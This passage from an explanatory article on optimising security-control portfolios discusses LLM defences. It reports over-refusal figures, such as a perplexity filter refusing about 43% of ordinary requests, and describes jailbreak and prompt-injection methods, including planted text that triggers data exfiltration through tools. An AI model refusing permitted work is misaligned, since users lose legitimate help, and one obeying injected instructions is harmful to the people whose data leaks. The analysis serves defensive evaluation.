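where Pᵥ is the share of attacks aimed at vulnerability v, Sᵥ(x) is the chance that such an attack succeeds, and λᵥ is the damage. Khouzani and colleagues calculate Sᵥ under three alternative assumptions. Suppose that one control blocks 60% of attempts and another blocks 50%. If the effects add up, the pair blocks everything, since the total cannot exceed 100%. If the controls act independently, it blocks 80%. If whatever gets past the better control also gets past the other, it blocks only 60%; they call this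 model "best-of".

The independent version multiplies miss rates, and fast solvers for mixed-integer linear programs cannot handle such products. In these programs, some variables are whole numbers and every formula is a sum of variables multiplied by constants. The researchers therefore treat attacks on a vulnerability as a flow of size 1 that passes through the controls in turn. At each control, the flow can pass only through the level chosen in the plan, which may be level 0, meaning no control. The flow is multiplied by that level's miss rate, a constant, before it reaches the next control. With the two controls above, the flow falls from 1 to 0.4 and then to 0.2. The final flow equals the product of the miss rates, but the problem remains linear because each step multiplies a variable by a constant.

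The case study has 37 vulnerabilities and 27 controls for a small or medium-sized company. The controls have 75 levels in total, which allows more than 100 trillion plans. An ordinary laptop found an exact optimum for one set of weights in under a second with the additive model, under ten seconds with best-of and under a minute with the independent model. The researchers estimate that genetic algorithms and similar searches would take days, with no guarantee of an optimum.

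To find the important controls, Khouzani and colleagues counted how often each one appeared in the plans on the frontier. Network firewalls came first or second under every model, and patching was always in the top four. The rankings of other controls depended heavily on the assumptions. Policies for handling incidents ranked sixth when effects added up and attackers kept to fixed targets, but last under best-of when attackers moved to the most damaging weakness. The counts come from weighted sums, which they acknowledge may miss some plans. Their conversion also works with limits.

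They checked the results against recommendations from SANS, a security training institute, and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency. Both recommend patching, application whitelisting, secure configuration and control of user access, and these ranked between fourth and ninth under the best-matching model. This is weak confirmation because the researchers took their list of controls from SANS and estimated the effects themselves. They say a rigorous test would resemble a clinical trial, which they considered infeasible because of cost and security.

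### Total protection or attacks below a threshold

Risk itself can be split into more than one objective. *Risk management for cyber-infrastructure protection* (Schmidt, Albert and Zheng, 2021) describes each attack as a series of steps, each with a difficulty that controls can raise. One objective is the total increase in difficulty across all attacks, weighted by their consequences. The other is the weighted number of attacks whose difficulty passes the threshold beyond which the organisation considers the risk acceptable.

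Maximizing the number of attacks whose difficulty passes the threshold can conflict with maximizing total difficulty. Suppose the budget covers only one of two controls. The first raises the difficulty of one attack by 0.2, just enough to pass the threshold. The second raises the difficulty of another attack by 0.9 but leaves it below the threshold. The first control puts more attacks past the threshold, while the second adds more total difficulty.

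Schmidt and colleagues maximised total difficulty while requiring a minimum threshold score, then varied that minimum. Real data were too sensitive to release, so they generated six artificial data sets with advice from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre. The largest had 2,000 controls and 200 attacks, and the budget was a tenth of the cost of all controls:

| Portfolio on the frontier | Threshold score | Total difficulty added |
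|---|---|---|
| Most total difficulty | 56.4 | 632.6 |
| Near the middle | 66.9 | 596.5 |
| Highest threshold score | 71.1 | 431.9 |

Moving from the first portfolio to the middle one raises the threshold score by 19% and lowers the added difficulty by 6%. Moving to the third raises the score by another 6% but lowers the remaining added difficulty by a further 28%. Most organisations would choose a portfolio near the middle, but they can find it only if they compute more than the two ends of the frontier.

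In a data set with 100 controls, the 15 portfolios computed along the frontier used 36 different controls, and 13 of those appeared in every portfolio. An organisation could buy those 13 before its managers agreed on how to trade off the two objectives. The two objectives lead to similar portfolios when money is very short or plentiful, and the portfolios differ most at intermediate budgets.

### Jailbreak defences measured on several objectives

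For AI systems, *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides data for this kind of comparison. It reports tests of 11 jailbreak defences, applied one at a time to six small open models. The tests measured the share of unsafe prompts that the model answered, its accuracy on mathematics, instruction-following, health and law, its refusals of harmless prompts, and its use of tokens, time and energy. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies as compliance or refusal.

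Some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, were:

| Defence | Unsafe prompts answered | School mathematics | Health questions | Ordinary requests refused | Time (no defence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 81% | 53% | 1.6% | 1.00 |
| PPL: rejects prompts with improbable wording | 7.0% | 81% | 53% | 42.9% | 1.08 |
| ICD: adds examples of safe replies to the prompt | 6.5% | 81% | 36% | 4.3% | 0.81 |
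| LlamaGuard: a guard model checks the reply | 6.0% | 81% | 15% | 2.8% | 0.99 |
| Self-Defend: the model examines the request first | 1.5% | 81% | 14% | 4.4% | 1.08 |
| Self-Exam: the model checks its own reply | 7.5% | 81% | 52% | 5.1% | 1.12 |
| SmoothLLM: runs several altered copies of the prompt | 7.0% | 55% | 51% | 1.6% | 6.02 |
| Self-Paraphrase: rewords the prompt first | 31.5% | 64% | 12% | 5.1% | 1.13 |

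Zhang and colleagues do not compute a frontier, but their figures are enough to find one. On Llama, five of the 11 defences are dominated by an alternative across seven measures: the share of unsafe answers, five accuracy tests and time. Having no defence dominates Self-Exam and Self-Paraphrase. ICD dominates Retokenization and PriorityGoal, which are not in the table. PPL dominates SmoothLLM, with the same share of unsafe answers, accuracy at least as good on every test and far less delay. Self-Paraphrase also does worse than no defence on all seven measures on Mistral and Qwen, two of the other models.

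The frontier depends on the choice of objectives. PPL no longer dominates SmoothLLM once refusals of ordinary requests count, because PPL refused 42.9% of them and SmoothLLM refused 1.6%. Self-Paraphrase also gains a small advantage, refusing 2.8% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on Llama, compared with 4.8% without a defence. With enough objectives, hardly any option dominates another, so a company should include only the objectives that would affect its decision.

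Whether one control dominates another can also depend on very small differences. Apart from fewer refusals by some counts, SmoothLLM's only advantage over no defence is that its rate of unsafe answers is half a percentage point lower, a difference of about one prompt. It also causes a sixfold delay and lowers mathematics accuracy from 81% to 55%. This test probably undervalues SmoothLLM, though, because the prompts were plain harmful requests and SmoothLLM targets jailbreaks that use strings of odd characters.

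Zhang and colleagues suggest PPL as a default for general-purpose assistants because it preserves accuracy and adds little delay. But PPL refused 42.9% to 44.9% of ordinary requests on all six models. The recommendation makes sense only if refusing ordinary requests hardly matters, and it matters a great deal for a company assistant.

The results also vary too much between models for a company to reuse someone else's frontier. PriorityGoal, which tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, gave the lowest share of unsafe answers on a DeepSeek model (7.5%, compared with 18.1% without a defence), but on Llama it raised the share from 7.5% to 25.6%. Self-Defend cut unsafe answers on Mistral from 28% to 1%, but the model then refused 68% of ordinary requests and its score in school mathematics fell from 55% to 1%.

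### Pricing some failures and capping others

A frontier lets an organisation put off comparing harms with costs, but the organisation still has to choose a point on it. It can set a price on each harm, as Moulton and colleagues did with their average of $185,000 for leaked personal data. It can also limit how often each harm may happen and minimise cost within that limit.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose doing both. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, and it applies to the whole system around a language model, including its checks and human reviewers. The first step is to sort possible failures. Some have a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error or wasted staff time. Others can only be ordered by severity, such as a serious clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data. For a system s, the expected cost per request is

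C(s) = running cost + cost of retries + cost of human review + Σₖ pₖ(s) × Lₖ,

where the sum covers only the priced failures, pₖ is the probability of failure k and Lₖ its damage. The operator then has to

maximise U(s) − λC(s)

subject to pₖ(s) ≤ εₖ for every severe failure k.

Here U is the value of correctly completed requests and λ converts cost into the same units. Further limits apply to delay, exposure of private data and computing resources. Severe harms are not part of the quantity being maximised, so no saving elsewhere can make up for exceeding a cap on them.

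Abbas and colleagues subtract cost from value because dividing value by cost favours systems that do very little. Suppose each correct answer is worth $1. A system that answers 20% of requests correctly at 1 cent per request has a ratio of 20, and one that answers 90% correctly at 10 cents per request has a ratio of 9. Subtracting gives $0.19 and $0.80 per request, so the more useful system ranks first.

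The strongest reason for capping catastrophic harm is that the operator may not bear it. An operator that prices a leak by its own fines and legal bills leaves out the harm to people whose data escaped, so a deployment can look efficient because harming them costs the operator little. Abbas and colleagues therefore class a harm as severe by default if it falls on people who did not accept the risk, or if any price for it would be an assumption. Expected loss also treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10,000. A company can absorb a $10,000 loss every year, but a $10 billion loss would bankrupt it, leaving no later years over which to average the loss.

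### The price hidden in a cap

Economists can reply that a cap is a price that nobody has stated. Suppose that a company has three plans for preventing a disaster:

| Plan | Cost per year | Chance of disaster per year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $20,000 | 0.5% |
| Standard | $50,000 | 0.1% |
| Strict | $90,000 | 0.05% |

If the chance of disaster is capped at 0.2%, the standard plan is the cheapest one allowed. It costs $30,000 more than the basic plan and lowers the chance by 0.4 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if avoiding the disaster is worth at least $7.5 million. The strict plan would cost another $40,000 and lower the chance by a further 0.05 points, so declining it makes sense only if avoiding the disaster is worth at most $80 million. By choosing the standard plan, the company implicitly values avoiding the disaster at between $7.5 million and $80 million, whether or not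 anyone intended to set a value.

A cap can even imply inconsistent prices. With the (cost, risk) portfolios (0, 10), (5, 6) and (10, 0), a limit of 6 on risk selects the middle one. The company then pays 1.25 per unit to remove the first four units of risk but refuses to pay 0.83 per unit to remove the other six, which is hard to defend if the money is available.

This reply shows that caps involve trade-offs, but it doesn't show that prices are the better way to make those trade-offs. A regulator or an affected community may be able to agree that a disaster should happen less than once in 500 years without agreeing on a price for it. Abbas and colleagues accept that their caps are value judgements. Operators benefit from loose caps, so Abbas and colleagues want outsiders to help set the caps and operators to publish the reasons for them. They also want each cap to hold for every affected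 group, since an acceptable average can hide a much higher failure rate for some people.

Caps have practical weaknesses too. RADE applies them per request, so the permitted harm grows with traffic. At 100,000 requests a day, a cap of one in a million allows about 36 severe failures a year. A cap also gives no credit for doing better than required, which leads to portfolios with no margin. Schmidt and colleagues retested their portfolios with a 10% chance that the controls at any given step of an attack would fail. In the data set with 100 controls, the highest threshold score of any portfolio fell from 5.92 to an average of 4.36, a loss of 26%. The portfolio chosen for total difficulty lost 14% of its threshold score and 9% of its added difficulty. When they included these failures in the calculation from the start, they got better portfolios, mainly where the threshold mattered most.

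Finally, a cap may be unattainable. On the DeepSeek model, the best of the 11 defences still let through 7.5% of unsafe prompts, so none could meet a 5% limit alone. The company could test combinations, find more money, restrict what the assistant does or keep it offline. Relaxing the limit would cost the least, but it would defeat the purpose of having one. Solving the problem for a range of caps before choosing one shows what each would cost and which are unattainable. It also makes any later relaxation easier to notice.

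## Controls whose value depends on one another

The value of a portfolio can be far from the sum of its controls' separate values, as with access control and redaction in the test assistant. Let v(S) be the reduction in expected loss from portfolio S. The marginal value of a control c, given S, is

Δ(c | S) = v(S ∪ {c}) − v(S),

where S ∪ {c} is the portfolio S with c added.

Two controls are substitutes if they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, and complements if they are worth more. Guard models that catch the same jailbreaks are substitutes. Logs and a person to read them are complements, since neither is useful alone. Two controls that each close one of an attacker's two routes are also complements.

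A measure of value is submodular if a control never adds more to a larger portfolio than to a smaller one contained in it. In symbols, following Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*,

Δ(c | S) ≥ Δ(c | T) whenever T contains all of S but not c.

If each control always adds the same value whatever else is deployed, the values add up, as in the plain knapsack problem. The standard example of a submodular function is the area covered by a set of sensors, each of which covers a disc of ground. A new sensor adds only the ground that no other sensor covers, and this area never increases as the set grows. Guard models work the same way on a fixed list of attacks, provided that every guard sees the same messages and any of them can block. A new guard adds only the attacks that every other guard lets through, so the number of blocked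 attacks is submodular however much the guards overlap.

### Three rules for combining effects

Measuring every set is impractical, so most models calculate a set's value from its members. Khouzani and colleagues used three rules for this. If control c stops a share e(c) of one kind of attack, the rules give these results for a set of controls:

| Rule | Share of attacks stopped | Correct when |
|---|---|---|
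| Add the effects | Sum of the e(c), up to 100% | No two controls stop the same attack |
| Multiply the miss rates | 1 − product of the (1 − e(c)) | A miss by one control doesn't change the chance of a miss by another |
| Take the best | Largest e(c) | The strongest control stops everything the others stop |

All three rules are submodular. Under multiplication, for example, control c adds e(c) times the share of attacks that the existing controls let through, and that share falls with every purchase. The total reduction in expected loss is submodular too, because it sums the results for each kind of attack, weighted by probability and damage, and a weighted sum of this kind preserves the property.

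For guards that receive the same messages, the true figure must lie between the results of the first and third rules. It can fall outside that range when one control changes another's input, as a filter that rewrites prompts does. In *A multi-objective decision support framework for simulation-based security control selection*, Kiesling, Strauß and colleagues (2012) describe the combined effect of controls as "generally not cumulative". Instead of using a rule, they simulate attacks on a model of the organisation with a whole set of controls in place. The difficulty is then in representing how the controls interact in the simulation.

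### Why several risks are not a knapsack

With one kind of incident, taking logarithms of the miss rates still gives a knapsack problem, but an approximation guarantee then applies to the sum of logarithms rather than to the miss rate. A portfolio with half the best possible sum has a miss rate equal to the square root of the lowest possible miss rate. If the best affordable portfolio lets through 1% of attacks, a method that guarantees at least half the best sum may choose one that lets through 10%.

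With two kinds of incident, no fixed values for individual controls can rank the portfolios correctly. Suppose jailbreaks and data leaks each cause an expected loss of $100,000. Guard models G and H each stop 90% of jailbreaks and no leaks, while access rules A and B each stop 90% of leaks and no jailbreaks. One guard with one access rule leaves an expected loss of $20,000. Two guards leave $101,000, made up of $1,000 from jailbreaks and $100,000 from leaks, and two access rules leave the same total.

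No set of scores for the individual controls can always give better portfolios higher totals. G with A is better than G with H, so A would need a higher score than H. But B with H is better than B with A, so H would need a higher score than A.

### What greedy selection guarantees

The exact methods of Khouzani and Uuganbayar handle several risks, but they need a formula for the value of every set of controls. Greedy selection needs only each control's marginal value, which is the value it adds to the controls already chosen. It picks the control with the greatest marginal value, measures the remaining controls again with that one in place, and repeats. Choosing five controls out of 28 this way takes 28 + 27 + 26 + 25 + 24 = 130 measurements, compared with 98,280 to try every set of five.

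Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions*, proved that this procedure cannot go very wrong if three conditions hold: having no controls is worth nothing, adding a control never lowers the value, and the value is submodular. If all controls cost the same and the company can afford k of them, the greedy portfolio is worth at least

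1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of the best one. This is 75% for two controls and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows.

To prove this, let V be the value of the best portfolio of k controls and G the value of the greedy portfolio so far. Adding all k controls from the best portfolio to the greedy one would raise its value from G to at least V. Because the value is submodular, the marginal values of these controls add up to at least the gap V − G, so at least one of them would add at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy choice adds at least as much, so every step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏV.

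Greedy selection can come close to this limit. Suppose that the expected loss is 100 and the company can afford two controls. X prevents 50 of the loss and Y prevents the other 50. A third control, D, prevents 51, of which X would also prevent 26 and Y would prevent 25. D prevents the most on its own, so the greedy method selects it first. Adding Y then prevents another 25, for a total of 76, whereas X and Y together would have prevented all 100.

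A better method exists for particular menus of controls, but Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) showed in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* that no algorithm using a number of computations of the same order can give a better guarantee in general.

The guarantee improves when the controls overlap less. Dutta and colleagues measure overlap by curvature, the largest share of its stand-alone value that any control loses when the company buys it after all the others. If the curvature is c, the greedy portfolio has at least (1 − e⁻ᶜ)/c of the best portfolio's value. If no control loses more than half its value, the guarantee is 79%.

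Complementary controls weaken the guarantee for greedy selection and can remove it. For example, logs and a person to read them each have zero marginal value until the company has the other, so greedy selection may never pick either. The company can avoid this by listing such a pair as a single control with a combined price.

### Unequal costs

When controls differ in price, the natural rule is to buy the one that adds the most value per unit of cost. As with plain knapsack problems, this rule can fail badly on its own. Sviridenko's *A note on maximizing a submodular set function* (2004) restored the 63% guarantee with a method that tries every affordable starting set of up to three controls, completes each one greedily and keeps the best result. The number of evaluations grows with the fifth power of the number of controls. *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (2020) and *A Refined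 Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) later showed that starting sets of two are enough, which lowers the growth to roughly the third power.

With 28 controls, 28⁵ is about 17 million and 28³ is about 22,000. A computer can evaluate a formula that many times in moments. But if each evaluation requires attacking a real assistant protected by a different combination of safeguards, even 22,000 evaluations are far too many.

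The faster alternative is to compare the greedy portfolio with the best single control and take whichever is worth more. When values add up, this guarantees at least half the optimal value. For submodular values, the exact guarantee was unknown until November 2026, when *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*≈0.42944* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) proved that it is about 42.9%. In the worst case, the best portfolio contains two large controls that each take up about 46% of the budget, while many cheap controls each provide a little of the same protection at slightly better value for money. The greedy method buys the cheap controls first, and by the time they are no longer better value, neither large control fits in the remaining budget.

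If a control doesn't fit the remaining budget, the company should skip it and continue down the list, because stopping there lowers the guarantee to 35.8%. If no control costs more than a tenth of the budget, the greedy method alone guarantees 59%, so the worst case is a danger mainly when a few controls are very expensive.

### Access control and redaction

The study by Moulton and colleagues shows how far individual values can mislead. Their test assistant used a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The third control that they tried, a rule-based filter on replies called NeMo Guardrails, saved only $1,456. The expected losses for the other configurations were:

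| Attack | No control | Access control | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting personal data | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved documents | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 |
| Direct prompt injection | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 |
| Making the model repeat the attacker's text | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 |
| Prompts generated by an attacking model | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 |
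| Total | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 |

On its own, access control saves $294,746 and redaction saves $179,287. These savings add up to $474,033, which is $160,321 more than the total loss, so the two controls must be substitutes. Both prevent the same leaks of personal data.

Moulton and colleagues never tested the two controls together, but their figures put an upper limit on what adding redaction to access control could save. Redaction reduced the number of successful attacks in only two rows, personal data and generated prompts. (The small changes in the other rows come from the random simulation of losses.) With access control in place, losses in those two rows total $6,995 ($3,157 + $3,838), so redaction could save at most about $7,000. At the assumed price of $30,000, it would return no more than 23 cents per dollar, compared with the study's figure of $5.97 for redaction alone.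 Multiplying the two controls' miss rates gives a saving of about $5,100, or 17 cents per dollar.

By contrast, if the company already has redaction, access control still saves at least $115,000, or $3.85 per dollar spent, because redaction does nothing against injected instructions. But once the company adds access control, the redaction it bought first is worth almost nothing.

The study is more useful as an illustration than as a guide to which controls to buy. The researchers assumed equal prices so that differences in return would reflect effectiveness alone. If redaction cost $5,000 instead of $30,000, it might barely pay for itself as a second control. The model tested is also very small and, without controls, failed against all 500 direct prompt injections, so the starting loss may be much higher than it would be for a stronger model.

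The largest doubt concerns access control. The assistant answers from the model alone when it finds no matching document, so making the personal records inaccessible also changed how it handled other requests. This may explain why access control cut successful prompt injections from 500 to none, although it isn't designed to stop them. About 40% of access control's estimated saving comes from the two kinds of injected instruction. A real policy would leave documents in place for authorised users and might save much less on those injections.

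### Jailbreak defences tested together

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, September 2026) measures combinations of defences. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defences at three stages. Input guards block suspicious prompts, input modifications add to or alter the prompt, and output guards check the reply. Luo and Han first chose five strong attacks and discarded the defences that did the most damage to ordinary answers. They then ran the attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, with 100 harmful goals and 5 to 80 attempts per goal, depending on the attack. A goal counts as achieved if any attempt succeeds. The main score is the average percentage fall in achieved goals across the ten pairs of attack and model.

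Suppose that a company has enough memory for output guards with 15 billion parameters in total. WildGuard has 7 billion and the other three guards have 8 billion each, so it can run WildGuard with one other. Alone, WildGuard cuts successful attacks by 70.8%, GuardReasoner by 67.2%, LlamaGuard by 67.0% and XGuard by 15.8%. The predictions and measurements for the pairs are:

| Added to WildGuard | Effects added | Averages multiplied | Multiplied attack by attack | Measured | Change in answer quality |
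|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 138.0% | 90.42% | 84.2% | 81.4% | −8.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 137.8% | 90.36% | 83.6% | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| XGuard | 86.6% | 75.4% | 73.0% | 74.6% | −7.5% |

Adding and multiplying both ranked GuardReasoner as the best partner for WildGuard, but LlamaGuard made the better pair on both attacks and answer quality. A greedy selection that measured the remaining guards again after choosing WildGuard would have picked LlamaGuard, which adds 12.9 points to WildGuard, compared with 10.6 for GuardReasoner.

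The differences are small, however. The predictions are practically tied, favouring GuardReasoner by at most 0.6 points, and the measured gap is 2.3 points. The order also depends on the attack. Against ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to disguise the request, the pair with GuardReasoner let through 7 goals on Vicuna and the pair with LlamaGuard let through 11. Some of the variation is noise. When Luo and Han added two output guards to a pair of input guards, the success of one attack on Vicuna rose from 0 to 3 goals, although an extra guard can only block more. A company that cared about answer quality would probably have chosen LlamaGuard without testing any pairs, because alone it lowered quality by 4.1%, compared with 8.3% for GuardReasoner.

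The columns for multiplication show a larger error. Multiplying the average miss rates predicts a reduction of about 90%, while multiplying separately for each attack and model and then averaging gives about 84%, much closer to the measurements. The order matters here, as it did with several risks, because averaging first obscures the fact that WildGuard, LlamaGuard and GuardReasoner all do badly against the same attack, SequentialBreak, which hides the harmful request in a series of other prompts.

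Even the close match for LlamaGuard is partly luck, because the rule errs in opposite directions on two attacks. For DSN, which adds a string of text optimised on other models, it predicts 2 achieved goals on Vicuna, but Luo and Han measured 7. For ReNeLLM it predicts 16, but they measured 11. The first error suggests that the guards tend to miss the same prompts. The second probably arises because ReNeLLM makes up to 80 attempts per goal. A goal is safe only if every attempt fails, so two guards that catch different attempts can together protect goals that neither would protect alone.

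Prompt Guard, a small input guard, is a clearer example of a control that can add more when another is already in place. The ReNeLLM attack achieved 91 goals on Vicuna without defences and 94 with Prompt Guard alone. With WildGuard checking inputs it achieved 60, and adding Prompt Guard reduced this to 43. On GPT-3.5, Prompt Guard also didn't help alone but prevented 15 goals when added to WildGuard. The greedy algorithm's guarantee assumes that a control never adds more to a larger set, and these results violate that assumption. Averaged over all five attacks, however, the two guards are substitutes, since Prompt Guard cuts successful attacks by 54.0% alone but adds only 6.8 percentage points to WildGuard's reduction.

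### When the order matters

A value v(S) depends on which controls are in the set S but not on their order. That works for guards that each check the same text, but an input modification changes the text that the next one receives. Luo and Han tested two input modifications in both orders: a self-reminder, which tells the model to answer responsibly, and in-context defence, which adds examples of refused requests.

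| Input modifications | Reduction in successful attacks | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| In-context defence alone | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| Self-reminder alone | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Self-reminder, then in-context defence | 21.9% | −9.7% |
| In-context defence, then self-reminder | 30.5% | −13.9% |

The two are substitutes in one order, but in the other they achieve slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. About two-thirds of the difference comes from a single attack on GPT-3.5, which achieved 78 goals against the first order and 22 against the second, so the better order may not be better in general. An optimiser can handle order if each sequence is a separate option and at most one can be chosen, as with a control that has several levels. The number of options then grows quickly, because three modifications can form 15 sequences of one, two or three.

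### Three recommended combinations

From their measurements, Luo and Han recommend a combination for each of three priorities:

| Priority | Input guards | Input modification | Output guards | Reduction in successful attacks | Answer quality | Parameters | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Self-reminder | LlamaGuard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s |
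| Answer quality | Prompt Guard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | None | LlamaGuard, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Low memory | Prompt Guard, WildGuard | None | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

The combinations also cut successful attacks by 84.8% to 100% on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tested with a different set of 200 harmful goals. The two larger combinations refused 7% to 8% of harmless but alarmingly worded prompts, while the low-memory one refused 1.2%. The low-memory combination might therefore be the best of the three for a company whose customers often send such prompts, despite its lower score for answer quality.

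The delays that controls add can also depend on one another. In the security combination, the two input guards add 0.23 seconds on their own and the three output guards add 1.85 seconds, but all five together add 2.60 seconds, about half a second more than the sum. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) studies problems of this type, where an item uses more of the budget the more items are already in the set. No fast method can guarantee a fixed share of the optimum for all such problems. If the increase is limited, a greedy method can guarantee one, but its portfolio may exceed the budget.

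Luo and Han caution that they chose the best configurations within each stage and then combined them, which finds the best overall only if the stages don't affect one another. Two configurations that look mediocre alone might work better together. Their results show signs of such effects. The self-reminder alone cuts successful attacks by 18.1%. In front of LlamaGuard and WildGuard it adds nothing, but when the two input guards are also present it adds 2.1 points.

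The configurations they measured within single stages could form 1,604 combinations across two or three stages, and they tested eight of these against the attacks. Several of the eight beat the recommended security combination on some measure. One of them cut successful attacks by 98.2% but lowered answer quality by 14.3%. The other 1,596 could easily include a better combination.

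## Attack paths and the cheapest set of controls that closes them

An attack on the company's assistant usually takes several steps, and a control that reliably stops any one of them stops the attack. In an attack graph, each node is a state the attacker can reach, such as "planted text is in the model's input", and each arrow is a step from one state to another. A path from the start to the target is a complete attack.

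*Minimum-cost network hardening using attack graphs* (Wang, Noel and Jajodia, 2006) looks for the cheapest changes that leave an attacker no path to the target. It points out that a weakness can seem an acceptable risk on its own and still be one step of a serious intrusion.

Real attack graphs are too large to draw by hand. *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) generated them with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. Its first example had two target computers and four kinds of attack step. Adding two more computers, four more kinds of step and some new weaknesses increased the graph to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows. The graph contains every attack that the description of the network allows, but it omits attacks that depend on weaknesses missing from that description.

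### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to send out customer data. The attacker plants text in a document or on a web page, the text triggers a tool call, and the tool sends the data out. Filtering documents costs 3, filtering web pages costs 3, restricting the tools costs 4, and blocking outbound traffic costs 5. Assume each control stops its step completely.

Using only one filter doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can use the other source. The two filters are complements and cost 6 together. Restricting the tools is the cheapest solution, at 4.

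Now suppose the company overlooked an administrator account. Anyone who steals it can send data out without going through the model. Protecting the account costs 3.

| Controls | Cost | Closes the planted-text paths | Closes all paths, including the stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 3 | No | No |
| Restrict tools | 4 | Yes | No |
| Block outbound traffic | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Both filters | 6 | Yes | No |
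| Restrict tools, protect account | 7 | Yes | Yes |

Blocking outbound traffic is now the cheapest option, at 5. A company that had already restricted its tools would do best to protect the account as well, for a total of 7. If it had overlooked the account, it would believe it had closed every path for 4, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

The same result follows from writing the attack as a logical formula. Data gets out if

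(((documents or web pages) and tools) or account) and outbound traffic.

To make an "and" false, the company needs to falsify only one part, so it picks the cheapest. To make an "or" false, it has to falsify every part, so the costs add up. The minimum cost is therefore

min{5, 3 + min{4, 3 + 3}} = min{5, 7} = 5.

This shortcut works when each condition appears only once in the formula.

### When the problem is easy and when it is hard

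If each control blocks exactly one step, finding the cheapest set is a minimum cut problem, which computers solve quickly even on large graphs. Each step is like a pipe whose capacity is the cost of blocking it. Ford and Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the greatest flow from start to target equals the cost of the cheapest cut. In the example, up to 4 units can flow through the tools and 3 through the stolen account, but the outbound step carries at most 5. The greatest flow is therefore 5, so no set of controls that costs less than 5 can close every path.

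The problem becomes hard when one control can block many steps, as a software patch does when it removes the same flaw from several computers. Suppose there are two separate paths. A shared control that costs 4 blocks a step on each, and each path also has its own control that costs 3. The best choice is the shared control, at 4. But the flow method requires a price for every step, and if both steps carry the full price of 4, the result is the two separate controls, at a total of 6.

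Splitting the shared control's price into 2 and 2 gives the right answer here but can fail in other cases. If the second path's own control costs only 1, the method picks the shared control for the first path and the separate control for the second, at an apparent cost of 3. The real cost is 5, because the shared control's full price is 4, while the best solution still costs 4.

Researchers model this harder version by labeling each step and charging once to remove all steps that share a label. *Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (2020) traces the problem to system security. According to *Solving the minimum labeling global cut problem by mathematical programming* (2019), it is still hard on long, thin graphs, where many other graph problems become easy.

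Jha and colleagues showed that an analyst can check a given set of controls in time proportional to the size of the attack graph, by deleting the steps the controls block and testing whether the target is still reachable. Finding the smallest set that blocks every path is NP-complete. It is equivalent to listing the controls that would close each path, then choosing the smallest set that includes at least one control from every list.

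One proposed greedy method first finds a small set of attack types to prevent, then a small set of controls that prevents them. This can miss the best solution, because the smallest set of attack types may need more controls than a larger set. Another greedy method chooses controls directly, repeatedly adding the one that closes the most remaining paths per unit of cost. For N paths, its total cost is at most 1 + ln N times the minimum. This guarantee is weak, since the bound for 100 paths is 5.6 times the minimum. As with the knapsack problem, exact solvers often do much better than the worst case suggests.

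Some steps also cannot be removed directly. In Jha and colleagues' example, an intruder uses a writable directory to make one computer trust another, then logs in without a password. Ordinary users log in this way too, so an administrator may not be able to forbid it, but can write-protect the directory. For this reason, Wang and colleagues change only the conditions that hold before the attack begins, which an administrator can switch off independently. Noel, Jajodia and colleagues had earlier computed the same type of solution in *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*.

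### When the budget cannot close every path

Closing every path may cost more than the organisation has. In *Optimal Security Hardening Using Multi-objective Optimization on Attack Tree Models of Networks* (2007), Dewri, Poolsappasit and colleagues therefore looked for sets of controls that balance cost against the damage an attacker could still do. They used an attack tree, which has the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into "and" and "or" conditions like those in the formula above. Each condition the attacker achieves adds damage. Where the attacker has alternatives, the calculation counts the most damaging one.

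Their imaginary network had four computers, six attack scenarios and 19 controls, which allow 524,288 portfolios. They first combined cost and damage into a weighted sum and tried 21 weightings. Equal weights did not balance the two well, and the useful compromises appeared only when cost had a much greater weight than damage. A genetic algorithm that kept the two objectives separate found all the same portfolios and three more.

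They then required that the damage should not increase if any one control failed. Apart from buying nothing, none of the portfolios they had found passed this test. The portfolios that did pass were:

| Portfolio | Cost | Remaining damage |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0 | 58.8 |
| Patch the chat program on a terminal; restrict a directory on the mail server | 4 | 49.5 |
| Disable and also patch the chat program on the data server | 8 | 22.8 |
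| All four of these controls | 12 | 13.5 |
| Six controls | 21 | 10.5 |
| A different six controls | 26 | 0.0 |

Dewri and colleagues favour the portfolio that costs 12, which both disables and patches the same program. The patch is useful only if someone turns the program back on or the first control fails in some other way, so a calculation that assumes perfect controls would leave the patch out.

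### Controls that only make a step harder

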